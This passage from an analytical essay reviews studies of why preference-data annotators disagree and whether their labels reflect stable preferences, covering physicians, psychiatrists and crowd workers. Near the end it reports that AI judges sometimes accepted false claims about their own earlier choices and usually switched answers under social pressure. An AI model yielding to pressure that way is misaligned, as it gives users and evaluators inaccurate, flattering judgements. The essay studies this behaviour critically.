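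Annotators can also make the same mistake when nothing is wrong with their instructions. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that learned from people watching a flat image of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, because from that angle it seemed to be grasping the object. More viewers would not have helped, since they all had the same angle. In another experiment they cite, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

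In *TaP*, language models acting as annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of the sampled pairs, well above the rate for people. Models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, so their higher agreement is weak evidence that they were right more often than people.

The mouse records from de Langis and colleagues suggest how a shared mistake could enter ordinary preference data. Annotators read the beginnings of answers fairly thoroughly but skipped more and more words towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. Suppose that one of two answers about a drug is clear and friendly but gives a dangerous maximum dose in its last sentence. If 19 annotators in 20 prefer it because they never reach that sentence, any two of them will match about 90% of the time. The Spearman-Brown formula treats an error that everyone makes as part of the item's true score, so adding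 annotators would raise the estimated reliability without correcting the error. Checking the dose against an official reference would expose the mistake, but where no such reference exists, nobody could detect it from the agreement figures.

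## Why annotators disagree, and whether expertise helps

An agreement statistic shows how much annotators disagree but not why. Suppose two annotators choose differently between the two drug answers. One may have missed a sentence or may like short answers. Or they may have pictured different patients, or hold different views on how much risk a chatbot should let people take. The developer receives the same conflicting labels in every case, but the right way to handle them depends on the cause.

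When annotators disagree, managers of annotation projects often assume that somebody was careless. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that managers responded to low agreement by rejecting the work of large numbers of annotators and refusing to pay for it. If the task itself was unclear, rejecting work doesn't fix the problem, because the next annotators will face the same task.

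### Four sources of disagreement

Harvey and colleagues list five sources of trouble: annotators who don't follow the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, items that contain too little information, judgements that depend on personal beliefs, and annotators of the wrong kind, such as an AI model labelling data meant to record human preferences. Screening can exclude the wrong kind of annotator. For preference data, open instructions and missing information can be treated as one source, because both force annotators to fill a gap with their own assumptions. Personal beliefs are better split into taste and value, because people usually accept that others have different tastes but often think that people with different values are wrong.

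A mistake is a label that the annotator would withdraw if she saw what she had missed. An annotator who chose the friendly drug answer will almost certainly change her mind if someone points out the dangerous maximum dose in its last sentence. Feedback, retraining and shorter sessions can reduce such mistakes, and a developer can drop an annotator who keeps making them. Inconsistency that grows during a session also suggests mistakes, because a settled opinion would not weaken as the session went on. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a project to label arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. One annotator's labels were inconsistent, especially towards the end of each batch. The researchers suspected fatigue or overload and left that annotator out of the final round.

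A task is underspecified when annotators have to guess something that the right answer depends on. If the user asking about the drug doesn't give her age, one annotator may picture a healthy 30-year-old and another a frail 80-year-old with failing kidneys. The developer can test for this by telling both annotators the age and asking again. If they now agree, the developer should add the missing fact to the prompt, add a rule to the instructions or discard the pair. Retraining the annotators wouldn't help, because neither did anything wrong. Real users will still leave out their age, so the developer might also reward answers that ask for it.

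*Diverging Preferences* has a typical example of disagreement over taste. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and gets one answer of 356 words and another of 53. An annotator who prefers the short answer will probably stick to her choice after a second look, but she won't mind if someone else gets the long one. More training or context won't resolve this kind of disagreement. The developer can record how many people prefer each version, or let users set the length.

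Another prompt in the same data asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer suggests some, while the other says that physical discipline is not acceptable. An annotator who prefers the second answer probably doesn't want anyone to receive the first. As with differences of taste, annotators with different values still disagree after they look again and learn more facts, but each side thinks the other's choice is wrong for every user. Somebody then has to decide which answer the chatbot should give, or the developer has to keep the two sets of labels separate. For subjective tasks, Harvey and colleagues suggest improving the instructions or the labelling scheme. These changes can make the labels consistent, but on a question of value, whoever writes the instructions has chosen a side.

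These sources can combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which sorts disagreement by whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotator, notes that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous wording in systematically different ways. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict, from random variation. Any one of the four sources can produce both kinds. For example, a slip of the mouse is a random mistake, but annotators who skip the ends of long answers make the same mistake repeatedly.

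The most direct way to tell the sources of disagreement apart is to ask the annotators. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, had annotators review their disagreements and sort them into errors, subjective readings, and answers that differed but were all correct. Before this review, they had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and annotators usually recognised the other reading as valid. Some may have deferred to a colleague out of politeness, but the review still shows that a raw agreement figure can greatly overstate how much people differ.

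### What people disagree about in preference data

*Diverging Preferences* examines why annotators disagree in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref's labels came from 189 annotators recruited through Prolific, and HelpSteer2's from about 1,000 crowd workers recruited through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Most prompts came from real users. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, so the researchers obtained the individual labels from the dataset's creators and restored those examples.

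A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them chose a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Strong disagreement, where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, was more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

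The share of pairs on which annotators disagree also depends on how many people judge each pair. If every annotator has a 10% chance of choosing the less popular answer, two annotators will split on 18% of pairs and four will split on 34%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Disagreement rates from a dataset with four annotators per pair therefore can't be compared directly with rates from one with two.

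To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories in four classes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
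| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors or invented facts in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. Disagreements about safety, or between two kinds of refusal, appear only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from data Anthropic collected to study harmlessness. The mix of causes therefore depends heavily on the prompts, and a dataset of condolence messages or medical questions would have a different mix.

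The researchers concluded that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. But they assigned the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators to explain their choices. When three of the researchers independently labelled the causes for 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This measure was strict, because two readers agreed only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples were also small. With 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points from sampling error alone.

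A more serious problem is that none of the ten categories covers an annotator's own mistake. The "errors" class is for errors in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on the necklace question, a researcher who reads the pair later will see one long answer and one short one and probably record length as the cause. But most pairs differ in length, including those on which everyone agrees. To show that length drives disagreement, the researchers would need to find that the lengths differ more, or in some other way, when annotators disagree. The taxonomy is good evidence that there is usually something reasonable to disagree about, but weaker evidence that annotators were actually disagreeing about it.

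Some of the style categories may also belong under underspecified tasks. In one example, a user who has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" asks for an explanation, and one response is more technical than the other. Annotators who disagree here may have no general preference between technical and simple answers, and may only be guessing how much physics the user knows.

### Whether doctors agree more

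Experts should make fewer mistakes in their own field, and they can spot the gaps in an underspecified question more easily. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of how well chatbots answer health questions. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation and a response and decided whether the response met a written criterion. The judgements covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, response and criterion. In 94% of cases there were exactly two physician judgements, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

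Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the labels, coded 1 for met and 0 for not met, among its possible sources. Their model was

label = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

Differences in how strict physicians are in general accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how hard the criteria are to meet accounted for 15.8%. The researchers treat the remaining 81.8% as physicians' case-by-case inconsistency, and conclude that the limit on agreement in medical evaluation is largely structural.

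The residual includes more than disagreement, though, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose the criterion is whether a response tells the user when to seek emergency care. One response does so clearly and another doesn't mention it, so every physician marks the criterion as met for the first and not met for the second. The physicians agree completely, but their labels differ between the two cases. Neither the physician effect nor the criterion effect can explain that variation, so it ends up in the residual.

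The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of how much of the residual is disagreement. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed 22.0% of the time. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore

1 − 0.220 / 0.354 = 0.38

The variance of a yes-or-no label is half the probability that two random labels differ. That probability is 0.354 across all labels and 0.220 for two physicians judging the same case, so disagreement on the same case accounts for 0.220 / 0.354, or about 62%, of the variance. Differences in the physicians' general strictness account for 2.4 percentage points of this, leaving about 60. The other 22 points of the residual are differences between cases on which the physicians agreed.

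| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Physicians' general strictness | 2.4% |
| Difficulty of the criterion | 15.8% |
| Other differences between cases, on which physicians agree | about 22% |
| Disagreement about particular cases | about 60% |

Disagreement is still the largest part, but well below 82%. The doctors' chance-corrected agreement of 0.38 is almost the same as the weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2's crowd workers. The tasks are too different for this to show that doctors judge no better than crowd workers, but medical training clearly didn't eliminate the disagreement.

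The small physician effect means that few physicians were much stricter than the rest. They could still disagree about individual cases, since two physicians could each pass 77% of cases but pass different ones. Removing harsh or lenient annotators would therefore achieve very little here. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had judged.

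Missing information made more difference. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had already recorded whether the conversation involved uncertainty. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases without uncertainty and on 28.0% of cases where the user left something out or asked an ambiguous question (odds ratio 2.55, 95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Where the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself, they split on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01), though the confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.25 is compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

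The drug question suggests an explanation for the result on medical uncertainty. Two physicians can be equally unsure whether the drug works and still agree that a good answer should describe both trials and explain that they conflict. They are judging the answer, which has to report that the evidence is unsettled. But if the user hasn't given her age, they may disagree because each is judging the answer for a different patient.

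This supports the idea that underspecified tasks cause disagreement, but it falls short of the test described above because nobody supplied the missing facts and asked the same physicians again. The study compared different conversations, which may also have differed in other ways. The uncertainty labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split, so most of the disagreement has some other cause. That cause could be stable differences of opinion or momentary lapses, and the data can't separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice.

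Physicians also disagree more about borderline responses than about clearly good or bad ones. This is partly true by definition, since physicians disagree about any response that only half of them pass. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *ClinConsensus* using a different method. Two groups of Chinese physicians independently judged the same responses from 11 AI models to 250 cases, with 30 criteria per case, for a total of 82,500 matched decisions. Agreement varied between models, and much of the difference came from responses that were broadly plausible but left important points implicit, such as when to go to an emergency department. Physicians may differ on whether an implied warning counts as a warning.

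Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1. For each label, F1 is twice the number of decisions on which both groups gave that label, divided by the total number of times they used it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the 11 models, with a mean of 0.772. Both groups marked slightly more than half the criteria as met, so chance would give about 0.5, and 0.772 corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.54. This is higher than in HealthBench, even though one group was mostly doctors still in training and everyone in the other was more senior. Each set of 30 criteria combined general criteria with case-specific ones, many of which named specific drugs, doses or test results and so may have left less to interpret. Other staff also checked the annotators' work in both groups, which could have raised agreement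 too.

Outside medicine, experts seem to find the same items hard as everyone else does. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject-matter experts, other human coders and language models on the same texts. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time where the models largely agreed with each other, but 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Agreement among the other coders fell in much the same way. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence. Experts agreed with each other more than non-experts did in the first round, with an alpha of 0.383 compared with 0.290, but their agreement was still low.

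### Three psychiatrists with three standards

In mental health, experts may disagree about what a good answer is even when they have the same facts. Jafari and colleagues designed their study to test whether this explains the low agreement. The invented messages were about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, drinking and attention disorders, and varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. The three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on sample responses. They then rated every response separately, without knowing which model wrote it, and later explained their approach in interviews.

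On all eight scales, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was below 0.30. It was highest for active listening, at 0.295, and averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.556. The psychiatrists agreed least on the boundaries scale, which covers advice on when to seek professional help as well as the limits of an AI. Averaging raised the ICC there only from 0.087 to 0.223.

Disagreement was somewhat greater for the most dangerous topics. Ratings of responses about suicidal thoughts differed from the three psychiatrists' average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for attention disorders. This gap of 0.137 has a confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256, so it is probably real but small on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive categories, although the figure for responses to users with hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

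The psychiatrists also differed in consistent directions. Expert A gave higher scores than Expert C in 52% of comparisons and lower scores in only 15%. In the interviews, each described a different outlook. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the person close the chat. Expert C stressed that a response suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another, and that a chatbot has no information about who its users are or whom they can turn to.

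These outlooks led to different standards for boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this a genuine disagreement about values, and doubt that more discussion would resolve it. There is no correct answer for the psychiatrists to find. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." They had also already had a training session, and pressing them further might only make them conform to each other.

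Part of the gap may come from the rating scale. For boundaries, a score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a score of 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. Read literally, the scale rules out a 4 for any response without a disclaimer, which fits Expert C's many 2s better than Expert A's 4s. But the description of a 2 combines two faults, so a response that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious place on the scale. The psychiatrists may also hold different values, but a clearer scale might have brought their scores much closer together.

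The paper's reading of the two harm scales is also doubtful. Expert C gave high scores on both, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that this psychiatrist saw the most danger. In the printed rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If Expert C followed the rubric, this psychiatrist thought the responses were safer than the other two experts did, while still being the strictest about boundaries. Those views are compatible, but they differ from the position the paper describes.

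The study also included only three psychiatrists, each with a different outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from one person's habits. The interviews took place after the ratings, and people may describe their past decisions as more principled than they were. The study shows that trained experts can apply different standards after the same preparation, but it's uncertain how often those standards reflect a deep difference in values.

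### How far better instructions can go

The opposing view is that most disagreement comes from vague instructions and too little training, and that improving both would remove it. The clearest evidence is an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). It randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

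| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking for an impersonal judgement made no difference by itself, and neither did a short definition. Annotators who had only the definition tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal opinions, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, even though people's beliefs on the subject differ widely.

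Other projects have had similar success. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, annotators with doctoral-level training decided whether a report contained particular pieces of knowledge. They were instructed not to fill gaps from their own knowledge or give credit for merely mentioning the topic. Kappa was 0.841 across 3,695 decisions, before any disagreements were resolved. In the project on unstated arguments, alpha among three annotators rose from 0.018 to 0.454 as the researchers refined the guidelines. The biggest gain came after they specified which controversial content counted.

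Agreement on mental-health labels can improve too. For *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators sorted statements from supportive conversations into nine categories of psychological defence. After each practice round, they discussed their disagreements and updated the instructions. Kappa rose from 0.426 in the second round to 0.667 in the fourth, although it had dropped in the second round after a change of procedure. It was 0.639 in the main project, where suggestions from an automated system may have helped the two annotators agree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies with a kappa of 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, but 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the user had said. Agreement between experts in this field therefore depends heavily on the question and is not always low.

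Practice without better instructions seems to raise agreement much less. When the annotators in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* relabelled their first texts at the end of the project, alpha rose only from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose slightly among experts, to 0.405, and did not rise among non-experts.

When a team comes to agree through discussion, people who join later may also not label items the same way. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones for the third round and labelled 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while the other two labelled 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer's agreement with each of them was only about 0.1 (AC1). The newcomer may not have learned the conventions the others shared, or may have had a different idea of what stigma is. Either way, the written guidelines at that stage were not enough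 to make the labels match.

HealthBench gives some reason to doubt that rewording criteria would be enough. Differences among its 34 criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria with more evaluative language produced only very slightly more disagreement. But this compares only existing criteria, all general enough to apply to many conversations, so it can't show what would happen if physicians had guidelines as detailed as those for the Twitter posts.

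The opposing view is therefore right about a good deal of disagreement, including some that looks like a clash of principles. But in the experiment with Twitter posts, the guidelines only changed the question to one that annotators could answer without consulting their own beliefs. Nobody's mind was changed about what is hateful. Röttger and colleagues call this use of guidelines prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief that the guidelines set out. They contrast it with descriptive annotation, which records annotators' own beliefs. A company that has decided on a content policy needs labels that follow it, and a written rule has the advantage that outsiders can read it and object to it. A developer who wants to know what people think of a response would learn very little from annotators who had followed the company's rule.

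Röttger and colleagues warn mainly against failing to choose between the two. If annotators receive a vague definition and aren't told clearly whether their own opinion matters, their labels are neither a consistent application of one standard nor a survey of people's views. The psychiatrists were partly in this position, since they had a detailed scale but had to decide for themselves what counted as a clear statement of the AI's role. If the developer added a rule that any response without an explicit disclaimer scores 2 or less, Experts A and C would probably give nearly the same scores for boundaries, but they would still disagree about whether the rule was good.

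## Whether a recorded answer reflects a stable preference

No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody knows whether a doctor who failed a response would have passed it on another day. Nearly all preference data have this gap, because an annotator usually sees each pair only once.

Asking the same annotator again tests whether her answers are reliable over time. Consistent answers, like agreement between annotators, wouldn't make her labels a valid measure of medical judgement, because she might pick the longer of two answers about a drug every time. But if she would pick A today and B next week, her single label can't be a good measure of a lasting preference.

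In *Position*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind preference data: the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation (combining several people's labels) recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Researchers have often questioned the third assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. They argue that developers should check whether labels record preferences at all before choosing how to combine them.

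### Answers without a settled preference behind them

Some people answer a question without having an opinion on it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were barely related, apparently because many of them had no view. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes and attribute them to a wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator who has to score a routine "Hi there! How can I help you today?" may also give a score without having an opinion.

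The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference only when asked, from whichever considerations come to mind. For example, people told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate choose differently from people told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Two answers that report the same drug trial in these two ways could therefore receive different labels. The form of the question matters too, because people sometimes choose A over B directly but rate B higher on a scale. A constructed preference can still be useful. An annotator who favours A in three settings out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent. The labels become misleading when something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, decides the choice.

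Annotators may also have firm preferences but understand the question differently. If they are asked which condolence message is more helpful, one may choose the more comforting message, another the more informative one, and a third the one the user could send without changes. Each would make the same choice again next month, so checking annotators' consistency over time can't detect the problem. Developers have to ask annotators how they understood "helpful", or test whether groups that agree on similar questions disagree on this one.

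### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small, direct test of whether preferences are stable. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

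If people always chose one side, a rate of 68% would mean that they picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Outright reversals may be rarer than this suggests, because some participants may have switched only to "about the same". The sample is too small to show that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones. The researchers still used only strong preferences to test their reward model, whereas developers commonly count slight and strong preferences the same.

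Contested questions seem to produce less stable answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), 52 people answered the same moral scenarios more than once. Most were more than 90% consistent across controversial and uncontroversial scenarios together, but on the controversial ones individual consistency ranged from 50% to 100%.

People can answer a single question inconsistently even when the trait it measures is stable. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports on 200 people who answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer to 80% of items from a general survey of attitudes, but to only 58% of items on a personality questionnaire. But when the researchers combined the personality items into trait scores, scores from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.88.

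Annotators whose ratings are stable can also disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in the opposite order, every rating was within one point of the original. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was only 0.33 to 0.61, depending on the kind of similarity.

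Another test compares what people say they value with what they reward. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from many countries stated their priorities and then rated chatbot replies in live conversations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared those priorities with the ratings. Participants who gave a quality high priority tended to favour replies from models that other participants had found strong on it, but did not favour replies whose text scored higher on the researchers' automatic measures of it. The link was clearer for concrete requests, since people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. Chen and colleagues found stable personal differences, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. Information about the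 individual improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 annotators each rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Few items in either dataset repeat exactly, so Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts from the same annotator. They used a language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and paired prompts whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.90 in PRISM or 0.70 in PluriHarms, where 1 is identical. A pair counted as inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more, as they did in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

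Both percentages include differences that may be reasonable. PRISM participants scored replies, but the matching compared prompts. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, so in the other 71 the participant may have liked one reply more. The 55% rate from a robustness check on about 44,000 PRISM pairs is even harder to interpret, because most of those pairs probably compare different models' replies to the same prompt, which participants had good reason to score differently. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, which yields roughly 42,000 such pairs.

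For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same, and classified each by what seemed to have gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
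| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The classification depends on the researchers' judgement. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they decided that nobody could about a greeting. This helps explain why all 18 cases with generic content were classified as non-attitudes. The other seven non-attitudes were all on factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and none of those was a non-attitude, so the exercise provides little evidence about how often people lack opinions on contested questions.

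It also can't show how often people score identical replies inconsistently, because only cases with a gap of at least 15 points were included. Kirk and colleagues examined a different set of 44 cases, in each of which the same participant scored identical replies, nearly always side by side. The median gap was one point and the average was 5.8.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat their 44 cases as ratings from different occasions, but some may reflect PRISM's interface more than any change of mind. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how, after the opening turn, participants saw two replies from the same model and rated both before choosing one. If the model wrote the same reply twice, a participant may have scored one copy higher just to mark a choice. Several of the published examples, such as a reply to a user's thanks for advice, clearly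 come from the middle of a conversation, where this could have happened.

A simpler objection is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varies with the content and wording. But one participant gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the question, and probably hadn't read it. For a greeting, you can't tell from the scores whether an annotator was careless or had no opinion, and a developer would discard the label either way. The difference matters on a contested question, because a careless annotator may have a real view and could give it on a second look.

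### When different wording changes the harm rating

PluriHarms offers a better test of whether wording affects judgements. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs equivalent, but in the other four they expected one prompt to seem more harmful, for instance because it targeted younger children. About two-thirds of the 240 inconsistencies come from those four pairs, where a difference in ratings could be correct. On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

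| Subject of the equivalent prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Gap of more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The common reply that inconsistencies average out at scale holds for the security prompts but not for the reactor prompts. On the security prompts, more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating by over 30 points, but in both directions, and the averages differ by only about one point. On the reactor prompts, the average changes by 15 points, and adding annotators would not remove the gap. One annotator gave the first wording 100 and the second 0. Annotators may have reacted to superficial wording, or they may have seen a real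 difference between a request that mentions ignoring alarms and one that mentions maximising power output. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, provides strong evidence that averaged preferences are reproducible. The study repeatedly split its data into random halves, and the aggregate preferences from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. But a bias from the shared interface or wording would affect both halves equally, so it would not lower that figure.

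### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure to find out whether inconsistency affects collective verdicts. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency.

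This measure can penalise good judgement. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods has high variance within that theme, while one who gives every self-harm prompt 60 looks consistent despite ignoring what the user wants.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and would not cancel out like random noise. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that gap. It would also remove many of the more permissive annotators, so filtering to improve data quality would change whose views the ratings represent.

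They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In this simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. The appendix gives a smaller figure. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Together these make 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. Some flips would also occur with any change of panel, because a small change in ratings can flip the verdict on prompts rated close to 50. Dropping a random half of the annotators would show how many.

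Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models on the filtered labels, and they describe the effect of filtering on performance as an open question.

### Choices that annotators didn't notice had changed

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if their choice was switched. The method comes from choice-blindness experiments, in which people choose between two faces and are then asked to explain why they chose the one they had rejected. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to each judge 20 pairs of AI responses from the conversations Anthropic published in 2022. After half of the choices, participants saw a single response labeled as their choice and had to justify choosing it. In four of these ten cases, it was the response they had rejected.

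Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unreported. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response in its place, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The written reasons suggest that fewer people were fooled than the 91% implies. The reasons matched the response on the screen in 42 cases (21%) and the one the participant had originally chosen in 69 (34.5%). Another 71 were too vague to match to either. Many participants evidently remembered something about their real choice, even though they didn't report the swap.

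The experiment also didn't test whether people would make the same choice again. Participants chose before the swap, so ordinary annotation software would already have stored the right label. The result is stronger evidence against trusting people's explanations than against trusting their labels, because people can sincerely defend a choice they never made. A plausible written reason submitted with a label therefore doesn't prove that the annotator has a firm preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapped choices influenced what people chose later, which suggests that preferences can change.

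Wu gave fifteen AI judges a similar test. After a judge had chosen a response and explained why, the next message calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine judges accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The judges could still read their own explanations in the conversation. When Wu had them give their initial choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. Judges yielded much more often to social pressure. When a message correctly stated a judge's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median judge switched in 91.4% of trials. The test included older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, so current judges may behave differently.

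### How much label corruption a reward model absorbs

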